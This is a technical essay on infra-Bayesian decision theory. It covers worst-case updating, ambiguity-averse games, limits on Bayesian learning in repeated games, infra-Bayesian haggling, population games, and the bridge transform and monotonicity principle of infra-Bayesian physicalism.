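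In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2007) call the imaginary adversary in the worst-case rule a bookie and treat his contest with the agent as a zero-sum game. They prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own, and that the agent's equilibrium strategy minimises her worst-case expected loss. In the endgame, A and B each have a bookie. A's bookie sets B's probability of winning at 0.6, and B's bookie sets it at 0.3. At most one of these values can be right, which explains the extra 0.3.

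It also matters when the bookie chooses. In one of Grünwald and Halpern's examples, an agent predicts a bit that is 1 with probability 2/3, and she loses 1 if she is wrong. Before predicting, she sees another bit, but she doesn't know how the two are related. If the bookie must choose before she looks, her best rule is to predict 1 whatever she sees, with an expected loss of 1/3. If he can choose after she looks, the probability of a 1 given the bit she saw could be anything from 0 to 1, so her best rule is to toss a fair coin, with an expected loss of 1/2.

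An agent who first conditions every distribution in her set on what she sees, then applies the worst-case rule, will toss the coin. A real opponent who gains what she loses would therefore give up as much as 1/6 to show her a bit that may be irrelevant. This can't happen to infra-Bayesian agents, because they stick to the policy they judged best at the start.

### Not knowing which game it is

Economists call the attitude behind the worst-case rule ambiguity aversion. Gopalkrishnan and Varma (2014), in *Playing games in an uncertain world*, study games in which every player has this attitude towards the rules themselves, and everyone knows it. In their main example, Row and Column play one of three zero-sum games, depending on which of three possible worlds is the real one. Let Row's loss be 2 minus her payoff, and Column's loss be 3 minus Row's loss. Row's losses are then

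$$\text{World 1: }\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{World 2: }\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{World 3: }\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Row can't tell world 1 from world 2, and Column can't tell world 2 from world 3. Neither has probabilities for the worlds. In the equilibrium that Gopalkrishnan and Varma compute, Row plays each row with probability 1/2 in worlds 1 and 2, and plays the second row in world 3. Column plays each column with probability 1/2 in world 1, and plays the first column with probability 0.6 in worlds 2 and 3.

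| Real world | Row's expected loss | Column's expected loss | Row's evaluation | Column's evaluation | Sum of evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 |

In world 2, Row fears that she is in world 1, so the evaluations add up to 0.8 more than the losses. Both players would apparently prefer a guaranteed split, in which Row loses 1.6 and Column loses 1.4, to playing the game. But in world 1 Column would refuse this split, because he expects to lose only 1 by playing. If he accepts it, Row can infer that she is not in world 1. Her expected loss from playing is then only 1.2, so she should withdraw. The chess players don't have this problem, because they know the same things and an offer reveals nothing. Agreement is therefore more secure when the players lack the same information than when each has private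 information.

Gopalkrishnan and Varma prove that an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many players, moves and worlds. They use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist. The theorem requires each player's best replies to form a convex set. This holds because the worst-case loss of a mixture of two strategies is never more than the same mixture of their worst-case losses.

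Mixing can even be strictly better than every move in the mixture. In another of their examples, with payoffs subtracted from 3 to give losses, a player loses 2 in one possible game and 0 in the other with the first move, and 1 and 3 with the second. The worst-case losses are 2 and 3, but a player who tosses a fair coin to choose between the moves expects to lose only 1.5 in either game. A Bayesian never strictly prefers a mixture to all the moves in it, and this difference matters a good deal when players try to learn about each other.

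### Why Bayesian players fail to learn each other

In a repeated game, players might remove their uncertainty by watching each other. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players learn to predict each other if each one's prior gives a positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is using. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth, and it is the realizable case with the other player as the environment.

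The condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose two players repeatedly play matching pennies, where each shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't. Each believes the other plays heads with some fixed, unknown probability, and updates on the moves they see. In almost every round, one move looks slightly better to each player, so they choose it with certainty instead of randomising as the other expects. They also switch between heads and tails as their beliefs change, so neither is using a strategy that the other thought possible.

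Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this is a general problem. In many infinitely repeated games, if the players' beliefs satisfy a certain diversity condition and both optimise, each chooses a strategy the other was certain he wouldn't play. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005), Nachbar proved a related result for a large class of repeated games. Roughly, if the players anticipate a rich enough set of strategies, and learn to forecast each other whenever each uses a strategy the other anticipated, then neither anticipates any of the other's best responses.

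Norman (2022) argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players only need to be able to learn *optimal* play, and that this weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers. These games include coordination games, where the players largely want the same thing.

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, make no assumptions about the players' priors or learning rules. They start with matching pennies for a dollar. In the only equilibrium, both players randomise 50-50, and each can predict the other's probabilities. Then they replace the dollar with an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the pennies land. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

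Suppose A predicts tails and therefore plays tails. If B predicts well, he expects this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. For both predictions to be good, at least one player must be randomising. But a player who maximises expected utility randomises only if both moves have exactly the same expected utility. If B thinks that A will play heads with probability 0.127, say, then he randomises only if his tastes satisfy an exact equation containing that number. After ten rounds, there are only finitely many predictions he could have made. If his tastes come from a continuous distribution, the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero.

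This version of the argument, which Foster and Young credit to Jordan, applies to players who care only about the current round. Their own theorem extends it to players who look ahead. In certain games, with probability one, some player never learns to predict, meaning the average squared error of his forecasts does not converge to zero. Foster and Young write in the published version of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that the predicted probability of some action is substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

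If players know that they are exactly opposed, each can work out the other's losses from her own, which removes the uncertainty about losses that Foster and Young rely on. Nachbar's results remain a problem for Bayesians because they are about beliefs over strategies.

Players who reason from the worst case also don't need to be exactly indifferent between their moves in order to randomise. A player who knows nothing about her opponent in matching pennies strictly prefers to randomise, and a small change in her tastes changes her probabilities only slightly. Her credal set always contains the truth, but only because it rules nothing out. In the game with ice cream, her strategy equalises her own expected losses across B's moves, while an equilibrium strategy would have to equalise B's. These requirements are the same when the players' losses are exactly opposed, so two such players in an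 ordinary zero-sum game can play an equilibrium without learning anything about each other.

### Infra-Bayesian haggling

When the players' interests are only partly opposed, this guarantee is usually disappointing. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee at least the payoff from mutual defection without learning anything. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post that develops an idea of Kosoy's, proposes a way for them to do better.

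Each agent has a finite set of hypotheses about the other and a prior over them. With losses defined as a constant minus the reward, the algorithm is:

1. Keep the hypotheses that are consistent with everything observed so far.
2. Among these, find the ones that promise the lowest loss.
3. Draw one of them at random, using the prior as weights.
4. Work out the policy that minimises the worst-case loss if this hypothesis is true.
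5. Follow the policy until an observation contradicts the hypothesis, then return to step 1.

Like Kosoy's bandit algorithm, this algorithm is optimistic. The agent doesn't average over its hypotheses and uses its prior only to break ties between equally attractive ones.

A hypothesis here is a finite-state machine. For each state and each action of the agent, it specifies which moves the opponent might make and which state comes next. One example is "he copies whatever I did last round". A hypothesis assigns no probabilities to the moves it permits, so a single forbidden move refutes it. Every agent also has a hypothesis, written ⊤ ("top"), that permits every move at all times. Nothing can refute ⊤, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses.

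The agent must be able to return to the starting state of any hypothesis, because otherwise testing one hypothesis could permanently prevent it from doing well if another is true. This requirement excludes an opponent who cooperates until the first betrayal and then defects forever.

The proposal relies heavily on password hypotheses. An agent with such a hypothesis believes that if it plays a particular sequence of moves, the password, the opponent will play along in some repeating pattern for as long as the agent keeps to it. The password has no meaning. Passwords of different lengths give two agents many chances to start the same pattern at the same moment.

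In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the loss is 0 for exploiting a cooperator, 1 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 3 for being exploited. Both agents begin with hypotheses under which they can exploit the other. Both defect, which refutes these hypotheses. They then try hypotheses under which they expect slightly higher losses, and so on. If they lower their demands at similar rates, they may eventually settle on mutual cooperation. An agent that lowers its demands much faster may end up with a loss of 2 while the other loses only 0.5. More likely, both will end up defecting, because ⊤ is simple and nothing can refute it.

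Since each agent has finitely many hypotheses, it eventually stops changing them, and the players then repeat the same sequence of actions forever. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* calls this a stable cycle, and Kosoy, in a review of the post, calls the resulting solution concept a haggling equilibrium. The hope is that a typical haggling equilibrium is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome would lower one player's loss without raising another's.

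Only the guarantee for a single agent has a proof. If the opponent's behaviour satisfies one of the agent's hypotheses, then as the agent becomes more patient its loss approaches, at worst, the loss which that hypothesis promises. The shortfall is at most

$$3(1-\gamma)\,|H|\,N^2R,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $|H|$ is the number of hypotheses, $N$ is the largest number of states in any of them, and $R$ is the range of the losses. For a thousand hypotheses with up to ten states and a range of 1, this is $300{,}000\,(1-\gamma)$. To bring it down to 0.01, the agent must care about roughly the next thirty million rounds. The post also proves that a sufficiently patient agent can use a larger set of hypotheses, and that these sets can grow to include every hypothesis of this kind.

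The claims about where two agents end up are conjectures. One is that players will find the Pareto-optimal outcome if there is only one, given enough password hypotheses of varied lengths. The argument is that the number of passwords grows exponentially with the number of states, while the number of ways the players can be out of step grows much more slowly, so they should coincide before they run out of passwords. The other conjecture is that two players end up either close to a Pareto-optimal outcome, or with one playing its minimax strategy and the other responding optimally. Kosoy's review is more cautious, describing the argument as informal and saying that there isn't yet a rigorous conjecture.

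With three players, the outcome may not even be efficient. In one example, each player asks for a reward of 1, 2 or 3, and they get what they ask for if the requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3). If the first two players both ask for 2, they get 2 each and the third gets nothing. All other requests pay nothing. Everyone starts by asking for 3. If they lower their requests at similar rates, the first two settle on 2, although (3, 3, 1) would have been better for all three.

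### What haggling offers to opposed players

If two players' losses add up to a constant, anything that lowers one player's loss raises the other's by the same amount. Every outcome is therefore Pareto-efficient, and the conjecture about two players is true of a zero-sum game whatever the agents do. This doesn't contradict the chess example, because haggling concerns the losses the players actually end up with, while the draw was better for both players by their worst-case evaluations before they knew who would win.

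In repeated matching pennies, where losing a round incurs a loss of 1, worst-case reasoning by both agents leaves the outcome largely undetermined. Suppose the agents reach a stable cycle in which they take turns winning. Each knows exactly what the other will do next and could win every round for a while by departing from the cycle. Neither does, because its hypothesis allows anything to happen after a departure. The same reasoning can also support a cycle in which one agent loses nine rounds out of ten, and how the wins are split depends on which agent's demands fell faster.

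The only protection comes from the guarantee for ⊤, which is very weak under this algorithm. The algorithm's policies are deterministic and ⊤ has a single state, so the best policy under ⊤ is to play the same move forever. In the worst case the agent loses every round, whereas tossing a coin in private would hold its average loss to 1/2. If both agents could randomise, ⊤ would guarantee each an average loss of at most 1/2, and since the losses add up to 1, each would average exactly 1/2. The algorithm would then need statistical tests to decide when to reject a hypothesis, and the post leaves this extension to future work.

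So for exactly opposed players, only the maximin guarantee matters, which is the best result a player can secure against every opponent. In most repeated games, patient players can sustain many outcomes above both their guarantees as equilibria, and haggling is an attempt to select a good one. In a two-player zero-sum game with private randomisation, the two guarantees add up to the total payoff, so there are no such outcomes to haggle over.

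### Mortal population games

Haggling also requires the same two players to meet repeatedly, since otherwise they can't lock in a cycle. A population game removes this requirement. Each role has a large population of agents, and in every round agents from different populations meet at random and play once. In the mortal version, each agent then dies with probability $1-\gamma$, and a newborn with no memories takes its place. Each agent knows its own losses and chooses its move by applying its population's policy to the history it has seen.

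The populations' state is the distribution of histories among their members. Whatever policies the populations follow, at least one such distribution stays the same from round to round. The proof considers only distributions in which a fraction $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ of each population has played exactly $t$ rounds. These distributions form a compact convex set, and the update from one round to the next is continuous and stays within the set, so it has a fixed point by Schauder's fixed-point theorem. From any starting point, the distribution of rounds played converges to these fractions, with the distance shrinking by a factor of $\gamma$ every round.

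At a fixed point, an agent faces a stream of opponents whose moves are independent draws from a single distribution. If its policy learns to respond optimally to any such stream, then the average behaviour at the fixed points approaches a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game as $\gamma$ approaches 1 and lives become longer. Even an agent that assumes the next opponent will play according to past frequencies meets this condition, as does a Bayesian whose prior includes every fixed distribution of moves.

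In the game between the guard and the thief, a guard prefers to watch the first room if more than a quarter of the thieves she has met entered it. A thief prefers to enter the first room if he has found it watched less than three quarters of the time. If clearly more than a quarter of thieves entered the first room, nearly all experienced guards would watch it and nearly all thieves would switch to the second room, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that clearly less than a quarter entered it leads to a similar contradiction. So when lives are long, about a quarter of thieves enter the first room and about three quarters of guards watch it, which is the mixed equilibrium.

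No individual has to randomise. The guards differ only because chance has given them slightly different histories, which is how the populations avoid the exact indifference that Foster and Young showed to be so improbable. The result doesn't require infra-Bayesian agents, and it covers only fixed points. It remains open whether the populations converge to a fixed point from most starting points, and whether every Nash equilibrium corresponds to one.

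## Why physicalist agents were required to prefer more computation

The players in all these games are Cartesian, so the monotonicity principle doesn't apply to them. Under that principle, Alice can want a program to run, but Boris can't want it not to. The principle came from the way a physicalist agent works out which computations the universe runs, not from a belief Kosoy and Appel already held that computation is good.

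### The liberal bridge transform

Kosoy told Filan that, informally, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. For example, if a screen would show 0 for one output and 1 for another, the universe is certainly running the program, but if the world would look the same either way, the agent can't be sure the program is running.

The bridge transform makes this precise. The agent starts with a joint belief $\Theta$ about computations and physics, which is an ultracontribution over pairs $(y,x)$, where $x$ is the state of the physical world. $\Theta$ can link computations to physics, for instance by including only pairs in which the number on the screen matches the program's output in $y$. The transform turns $\Theta$ into a belief about triples $(y,\alpha,x)$, where $\alpha$ represents the manifest facts. The agent then drops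 $x$, because different hypotheses may use different sets of physical states, and a loss function has to make sense under all of them.

Kosoy (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, spells out when a contribution $\theta$ over triples belongs to the original, "liberal" version of the transform, written $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$. It must meet two conditions:

1. *Support:* $\theta$ gives mass only to triples in which $y$ belongs to $\alpha$.
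2. *Substitution:* take any rule $s$ that assigns a computational universe to each computational universe. Replace $y$ by $s(y)$ in every triple, delete the mass wherever $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$. What remains must belong to $\Theta$.

The substitution condition is equivalent to an inequality that is easier to use in proofs. For every rule $s$ and every function $g$ with values between 0 and 1,

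$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathbf 1\{s(y)\in\alpha\}\;g(s(y),x)\big]\;\le\;\max_{\eta\in\Theta}\mathbb{E}_\eta\big[g(y,x)\big].$$

The support condition requires the physical world to be consistent with the true outputs. The substitution condition requires that if the physical world leaves several outputs open, the agent leaves them open too. In the simplest case, where the agent might hold a triple $(y,\alpha,x)$ for certain, the transform allows the triple if $y$ is in $\alpha$ and the agent's original belief allows $(y',x)$ for *every* $y'$ in $\alpha$.

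So an agent can't be certain of an output that nothing has computed, as Ogren points out in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. If its belief allows only computational universes in which 7×9 is 63, then every $\alpha$ that passes the substitution condition contains only those universes, so the computation counts as run.

This seems to make the computations the universe runs depend on what an agent knows. Kosoy and Appel answer that the agent is part of the universe. If it has learned that 7×9 is 63, its memory is now a physical record of that fact, and another agent who knows this should agree that the fact is manifest. They left a formal theory of such agreement for later, so two opponents can have loss functions on the same domain and still hold different beliefs about which computations the universe runs.

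### One program with two outputs

Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent knows nothing about which. The only physical object is a lamp, which can be green, red or dark.

If the lamp is green when the program's output is 0 and red when it is 1, the agent's belief allows only the pairs (0, green) and (1, red). If the universe were not running the program, $\alpha$ would be $\{0,1\}$, and with a green lamp the belief would also have to allow (1, green), which it doesn't. Only $(0,\{0\},\text{green})$ and $(1,\{1\},\text{red})$ are allowed, so the universe certainly runs the program.

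If the lamp is dark whatever the output, the belief allows (0, dark) and (1, dark). Then $\alpha=\{0,1\}$ passes with either output. But $(0,\{0\},\text{dark})$ and $(1,\{1\},\text{dark})$ also pass, because a smaller $\alpha$ requires that fewer pairs be possible. The agent concludes that the universe may or may not be running the program.

The lamp may also show the output unreliably. For example, it might be green with probability 0.8 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.3 if the output is 1, and otherwise red. Whatever the output, it is then green with probability at least 0.3 and red with probability at least 0.2. These add up to an overlap of 0.5, which is the highest probability that the transform allows for the program not running. The lamp behaves as if it showed the output half the time and, the other half, came on green with probability 0.6 regardless of the output.

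*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* proves this in general. If $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are the distributions over physical states for the two outputs, the highest probability that the program doesn't run is

$$1-d_{TV}(\phi_0,\phi_1),$$

where $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The upper bound follows from the substitution condition. Consider the mass on triples with $\alpha=\{0,1\}$ and a green lamp. If we replace the output by 1 everywhere, all this mass survives, and it now sits on (1, green), which can have a probability of at most 0.3. Replacing the output by 0 limits the mass with a red lamp to 0.2 in the same way.

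| Lamp | Highest probability that the program doesn't run | Alice's worst-case expected loss | Boris's worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the output | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreliable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always dark | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Alice, who loses 1 if the program doesn't run, prefers a lamp that depends more on the program's output. Boris loses 1 if it does run, and he is indifferent between lamps because, even if the lamp is always dark, his worst case is that the program is running.

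An agent with several rival hypotheses has to transform each one separately before it combines them. Suppose that under one hypothesis the lamp shows green when the program outputs 0 and red when it outputs 1, and under another the colours are swapped. Under either hypothesis, the universe certainly runs the program. But if the agent first mixed the two with equal weights, the lamp could be equally likely to be green or red whatever the output, and the program might not be running. Alice's worst-case loss would then rise from 0 to 1 only because the steps were done in the wrong order.

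### Why any computation might be running

Boris's problem extends beyond the lamp. Kosoy and Appel state in Proposition 2.4 that $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ is closed under adding computations. If we take a contribution in $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ and move some of its mass from $(y,\alpha,x)$ to $(y,\alpha',x)$, where $\alpha'$ is a smaller set that still contains $y$, the new contribution is also in $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$.

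The proof uses the inequality for the substitution condition, where $\alpha$ appears only in the requirement that $s(y)$ belong to it. Making $\alpha$ smaller can only change the indicator for this requirement from 1 to 0, so the left side can't rise and the inequality still holds. At the extreme, $\alpha$ contains only $y$, which means the universe runs every program under consideration. The transform includes this possibility whatever the agent believes about physics.

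Kosoy explained to Filan that this requirement comes from wanting to describe the world at different levels of detail, such as tennis balls, people, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields. An agent looks for finer descriptions that are consistent with the coarse one it already has, and it never knows whether it has reached the finest. Something beneath quantum fields might, for example, encode a great many suffering people.

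Kosoy and Appel prove two properties that make such a search safe. By Proposition 2.9, if an agent narrows its belief to a subset of the contributions it held possible, the transformed belief also narrows or stays the same. By Proposition 2.10, if we transform a belief about a more detailed description of physics and then forget the details, the result lies inside what we would get by transforming the coarse belief. In both cases the agent's worst-case expected loss can't rise, so its existing guarantees still hold when it learns something or describes physics in more detail.

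The closure follows from these properties. Suppose the machine with the dark lamp has a memory cell that holds the program's output but is too small for the coarse description to mention. In the detailed description, the universe certainly runs the program. By Proposition 2.10, the coarse belief must already have included that possibility. We can add such a cell to any description of physics and let it record the outputs of any programs we like, so the coarse belief must always include the possibility that all of them are running.

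Proposition 2.9 leads to the same conclusion even without hidden details. Suppose the lamp is dark and the agent learns, perhaps by a mathematical argument, that the output is 0. An agent that is certain of an output has to count the program as run. If the agent had ruled out that the program ran before it knew the output, learning the output would have added a possibility instead of removing some.

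So anyone who wants both refinement properties has to accept that no program can be ruled out. It is less clear that we should want them in full. A Bayesian would also admit that hidden details might be running anything, but would give most such stories a tiny probability and go on caring about the rest. The liberal transform gives them no probability at all, only a place in the set, where any of them can determine the worst case. (The conservative transform of 2025 gives up Proposition 2.9 in order to rule programs out.)

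### What happens to Boris's loss

Closure under adding computations is a property of beliefs. It becomes a restriction on losses through Proposition 3.1, which says that an agent with such beliefs can't tell a loss function from its monotone correction. The correction replaces the loss at each pair by the highest loss at any pair with the same outputs and at least as much computation:

$$L^{\max}(y,\alpha)=\max\{L(y,\alpha')\;:\;y\in\alpha'\subseteq\alpha\}.$$

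This function satisfies the monotonicity principle by construction, and if $L$ already satisfies it, the two are equal.

Kosoy proves that $L$ and $L^{\max}$ have the same worst-case expected loss over any set closed under adding computations. The value for $L^{\max}$ is at least as high because $L^{\max}$ is never lower than $L$. For the other direction, we start with the contribution in the set that has the highest expected value of $L^{\max}$ and move its mass at each pair $(y,\alpha)$ to the pair $(y,\alpha')$ at which $L$ reaches its maximum. The new contribution is still in the set by closure, and its expected value of $L$ equals the original contribution's expected value of $L^{\max}$.

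Boris's loss when the program doesn't run changes from 0 to 1, since the program might still run, so his corrected loss is 1 everywhere. The framework permits his original loss function, but he will behave like an agent that has no preferences.

Kosoy illustrated the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. It has no memory, so it can't experience going from one to the other. Let $R$ be the program that computes its action when it sees a red room, and let $G$ be the corresponding program for a green room. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see red, the agent checks whether the physical world would look different if it raised its left hand instead of its right on seeing red. If so, then under that hypothesis the universe runs $R$ and the agent sees a red room.

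If we ignore partial information about the outputs, there are four possibilities, and the principle requires

$$L(\text{neither})\ge L(R)\ge L(\text{both}),\qquad L(\text{neither})\ge L(G)\ge L(\text{both}).$$

Seeing neither room must be worst and seeing both must be best. The agent may prefer green to red or red to green.

Now suppose the agent likes green rooms, and dislikes red ones so much that it would rather not exist than see only red. The table gives one such loss function and its monotone correction.

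| Programs the universe runs | Loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 5 |
| $R$ only | 5 | 5 |
| $G$ only | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

After the correction, the agent cares only about whether it sees a green room. It no longer has any reason to avoid the red one, because it can never be sure that no copy of it is in a red room somewhere. This result is milder than the one for Boris, because the agent keeps one of its two concerns.

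### Counterfactuals and a gap in the argument

Proposition 3.1 applies to the whole transformed belief. But when an agent chooses a policy, it evaluates each policy $\pi$ using only the contributions whose mass lies on pairs $(y,\alpha)$ consistent with $\pi$, and takes the worst case over those. The proof works for this smaller set only if the set is also closed under adding computations, which depends on what "consistent" means.

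The simplest definition, which Kosoy and Appel call naive, requires the agent's source code to output $\pi(h)$ in $y$ for every history $h$ of actions and observations. The agent must therefore choose the outputs of every copy of itself, including any that someone has started with invented memories. Kosoy told Filan that such an agent could never learn, because it could never rely on its memories. An opponent with the agent's source code would be well placed to produce such memories.

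Under the preferred "fair" definition, the code has to output $\pi(h)$ only if $h$ is a real memory. This means that in every computational universe in $\alpha$, the agent takes the actions recorded in $h$ and its computer has been giving correct results. $h$ can still be a real memory if the agent sleeps or is switched off for a while, since only the sequence of actions and observations matters.

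The naive definition depends only on $y$. Adding computations changes only $\alpha$, so a consistent pair stays consistent, the closure is preserved, and Proposition 3.1 applies. The fair definition, however, depends on $\alpha$. When the universe runs more computations, more memories become real, and more of the agent's actions have to match its policy. A pair that was consistent with the policy can therefore become inconsistent with it.

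If the loss already satisfies the monotonicity principle, restricting to a policy preserves it. In the proof of another result, Kosoy handles this restriction by multiplying the loss by a function that is 1 on consistent pairs and 0 elsewhere. She shows that under the fair definition this function never falls as $\alpha$ grows, so its product with a monotone, non-negative loss is also monotone.

For other losses, the correction can change the answer. In one example, an agent chooses 0 or 1 and, if it chose 0, chooses again. Its possible behaviours are 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the second digit is what it would do after choosing 0. The physical world reveals nothing about which behaviour is true, and the agent's loss is 1 at the pair $(01,\{01\})$ and 0 everywhere else. The policy to evaluate is 00.

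- The pair $(01,\{01\})$ is inconsistent with the policy. The first choice is manifest, so the second is a response to a real memory, and it is the wrong one.
- The pair $(01,\{00,01,10,11\})$ is consistent with it. The first choice isn't manifest, so the agent doesn't answer for the second.

The policy 00 therefore has a worst-case loss of 0 under the original loss. But the monotone correction is 1 at both pairs, so 00 then has a worst-case loss of 1. The policy 01 has a worst-case loss of 1 under either function. This means 00 is better than 01 under the original loss, but the two are tied under the corrected one, so the claim that "we may as well assume that losses are monotone" is, strictly, not true of the fair definition.

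The gap turns out to be too narrow to help Boris. Every pair that is consistent with a policy in the naive sense is also consistent in the fair sense, because code that follows the policy on all histories follows it on the real ones. Write $V(\pi,L)$ for the worst-case expected loss of policy $\pi$. Then

$$V_{\text{naive}}(\pi,L^{\max})=V_{\text{naive}}(\pi,L)\le V_{\text{fair}}(\pi,L)\le V_{\text{fair}}(\pi,L^{\max}).$$

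Boris's corrected loss is 1 everywhere. As long as his belief leaves his own policy open, both ends of this chain and everything between them are 1 for every policy. The fair definition can preserve a preference that involves the agent's own unrealised choices, as in the example, but not a simple preference that some other program not run.

Kosoy and Appel describe the fair definition as tentative. When they published it, the only result in its favour was that the set of consistent pairs doesn't depend on what the policy would do in situations it prevents from arising.

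### A loss function for selfish agents

Kosoy and Appel also show how to turn an ordinary Cartesian loss into one that obeys the principle. Start with a loss $L(d)$ for every complete life $d$, meaning a sequence of actions and observations that runs up to the time horizon. Let $X$ be the set of histories that the agent actually experiences, given $y$ and $\alpha$. Each history in $X$ includes the agent's last action, and the universe must have computed that action too. The physicalist loss is

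$$L_{\text{phys}}(y,\alpha)=\min_{h\in X}\ \max_{d\text{ extends }h}L(d).$$

For each history that some copy of the agent experiences, we assume the worst possible continuation. Then we take the copy that has the best outcome.

Suppose that a life lasts up to three days and the loss is the number of bad days. One copy of the agent has two good days and then stops running. The worst continuation adds a bad day, so this copy counts for 1. If it had stopped after one good day, it would have counted for 2. Another copy has three bad days and counts for 3. The agent's loss is the lower of these counts, 1. A further copy with three good days would reduce the loss to 0, while any number of further copies with three bad days would leave it at 1.

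A physicalist agent considers only whether the universe runs its code on a given history, so extra copies with identical histories make no difference to it. Kosoy told Filan that the number of such copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies of a program, and perhaps they still do if we put them side by side. It is less clear how many copies there are if one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, or has thicker wires.

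In the ordinary case, where there is one copy of the agent and it lives until the time horizon, the minimum and the maximum have no effect. $X$ contains only the stages of one complete life, and the physicalist loss is the Cartesian loss of that life. Kosoy also proves that translating a Cartesian agent's belief about its environment into a physicalist hypothesis leaves every policy's worst-case expected loss unchanged. The proof assumes that the environment responds only to what the agent has actually done. It doesn't extend to a predictor such as Omega, who may simulate the agent in a situation that never arises, because a selfish physicalist agent counts the simulated experience as its own.

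The same method works for agents that care about something other than themselves. Conway's Game of Life is a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, and an agent might want it to contain gliders, which are small moving patterns. The agent can consider each stretch of the grid's history that the universe computes, assume the worst about the rest of the history, and take the best result over all the stretches.

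### Death, destruction and extra copies

The formula for selfish agents is only one option. A loss could, for instance, add up contributions from many programs instead of taking a minimum. But under every selfish loss that obeys the principle, the agent's death must be the worst outcome for given outputs, because the universe then runs less of the agent's code than if the agent had lived on. Under any such loss, creating another copy of the agent also can never make things worse, however badly the copy fares. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a world that never interacts with this one can't do any harm.

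Filan gave Kosoy the example of two programs, one a happy man and the other a man who wishes he didn't exist. Under the principle, an agent can't want the first to run and the second not to. Kosoy agreed, and called the principle "the weirdest and most controversial" part of the framework. She and Appel had written that the opposite preferences seem coherent and that people arguably have them, since we can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They listed several possible responses, from changing the theory to accepting its consequences.

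Kosoy and Appel also argued that the practical damage might be small. An AI that pursues a monotone version of what its user wants will choose wrongly if its only options are the destruction of everything and something even worse, but by then a great deal must already have gone wrong. It may also choose wrongly if it creates several separate worlds, some good and some terrible, but it would usually have no reason to do this. They found an exception when people's interests conflict. An AI looking for a compromise between Alice and Bob might make a separate world for each of them. If Alice's ideal world contains atrocities against Bob, the AI will count Bob's good world as a benefit to him but fail to count the atrocities as a harm.

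## Testing whether two losses can be opposed under the requirement

Boris has no admissible loss function because he wants one program not to run. Most conflicts are more complicated, so a modeller needs a test that works for any two losses. Such a test follows in a few lines from Kosoy and Appel's definition, though they don't state it.

### The test and its proof

Suppose that $L$ and $c-L$ both satisfy the monotonicity principle. Take two pairs $(y,\alpha)$ and $(y,\alpha')$ with the same outputs and $\alpha\subseteq\alpha'$, so that the universe runs at least as much in the first pair as in the second. The principle gives one inequality for each loss:

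$$L(y,\alpha)\le L(y,\alpha'),\qquad c-L(y,\alpha)\le c-L(y,\alpha').$$

The second inequality is equivalent to $L(y,\alpha)\ge L(y,\alpha')$, so the two values of $L$ are equal. Every $\alpha$ that contains $y$ also contains the one-member set $\{y\}$ as a subset, so we can compare each of them with $\{y\}$ and get

$$L(y,\alpha)=L(y,\{y\})\quad\text{for every }\alpha\text{ that contains }y.$$

So $L$ depends only on the outputs $y$. Conversely, if $L$ ignores $\alpha$, both inequalities hold as equalities, so both losses are admissible. Physicalist agents who obey the principle can therefore have exactly opposed losses only if those losses depend on what programs output and not on which programs the universe runs.

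Let $\Gamma$ be the set of all computational universes. To test a loss that satisfies the principle, the modeller only needs to compare its lowest and highest values for each $y$. The lowest is at $(y,\{y\})$, where the universe runs everything, and the highest is at $(y,\Gamma)$, where it runs nothing. The loss has an admissible opponent if and only if these two values are equal for every $y$.

The result also holds if the two losses are measured in different units, so that $w_AL_A+w_BL_B=c$ for some positive weights $w_A$ and $w_B$. Multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't affect whether it satisfies the principle, so the same proof applies to $w_AL_A$ and $w_BL_B$. The constant $c$ could also be different for each $y$, since the proof only compares pairs with the same outputs.

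Two agents who both care a lot about which programs the universe runs can't be even nearly opposed. For fixed outputs, the swings of two admissible losses add up to the swing of their sum, and neither swing can be negative. So if the sum never varies by more than 0.05 with what the universe runs, neither agent's loss can vary by more than 0.05 either.

### One program, and the opponent after correction

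Let $p$ be the program that Alice and Boris disagree about. Alice loses 0 if the universe runs $p$ and 1 if it doesn't, so her swing is 1 and she has no admissible opponent. A loss in this example consists of four numbers, one for each pair. To pass the test, the two numbers for each output must be equal, so opposed losses can depend only on whether the output is 0 or 1.

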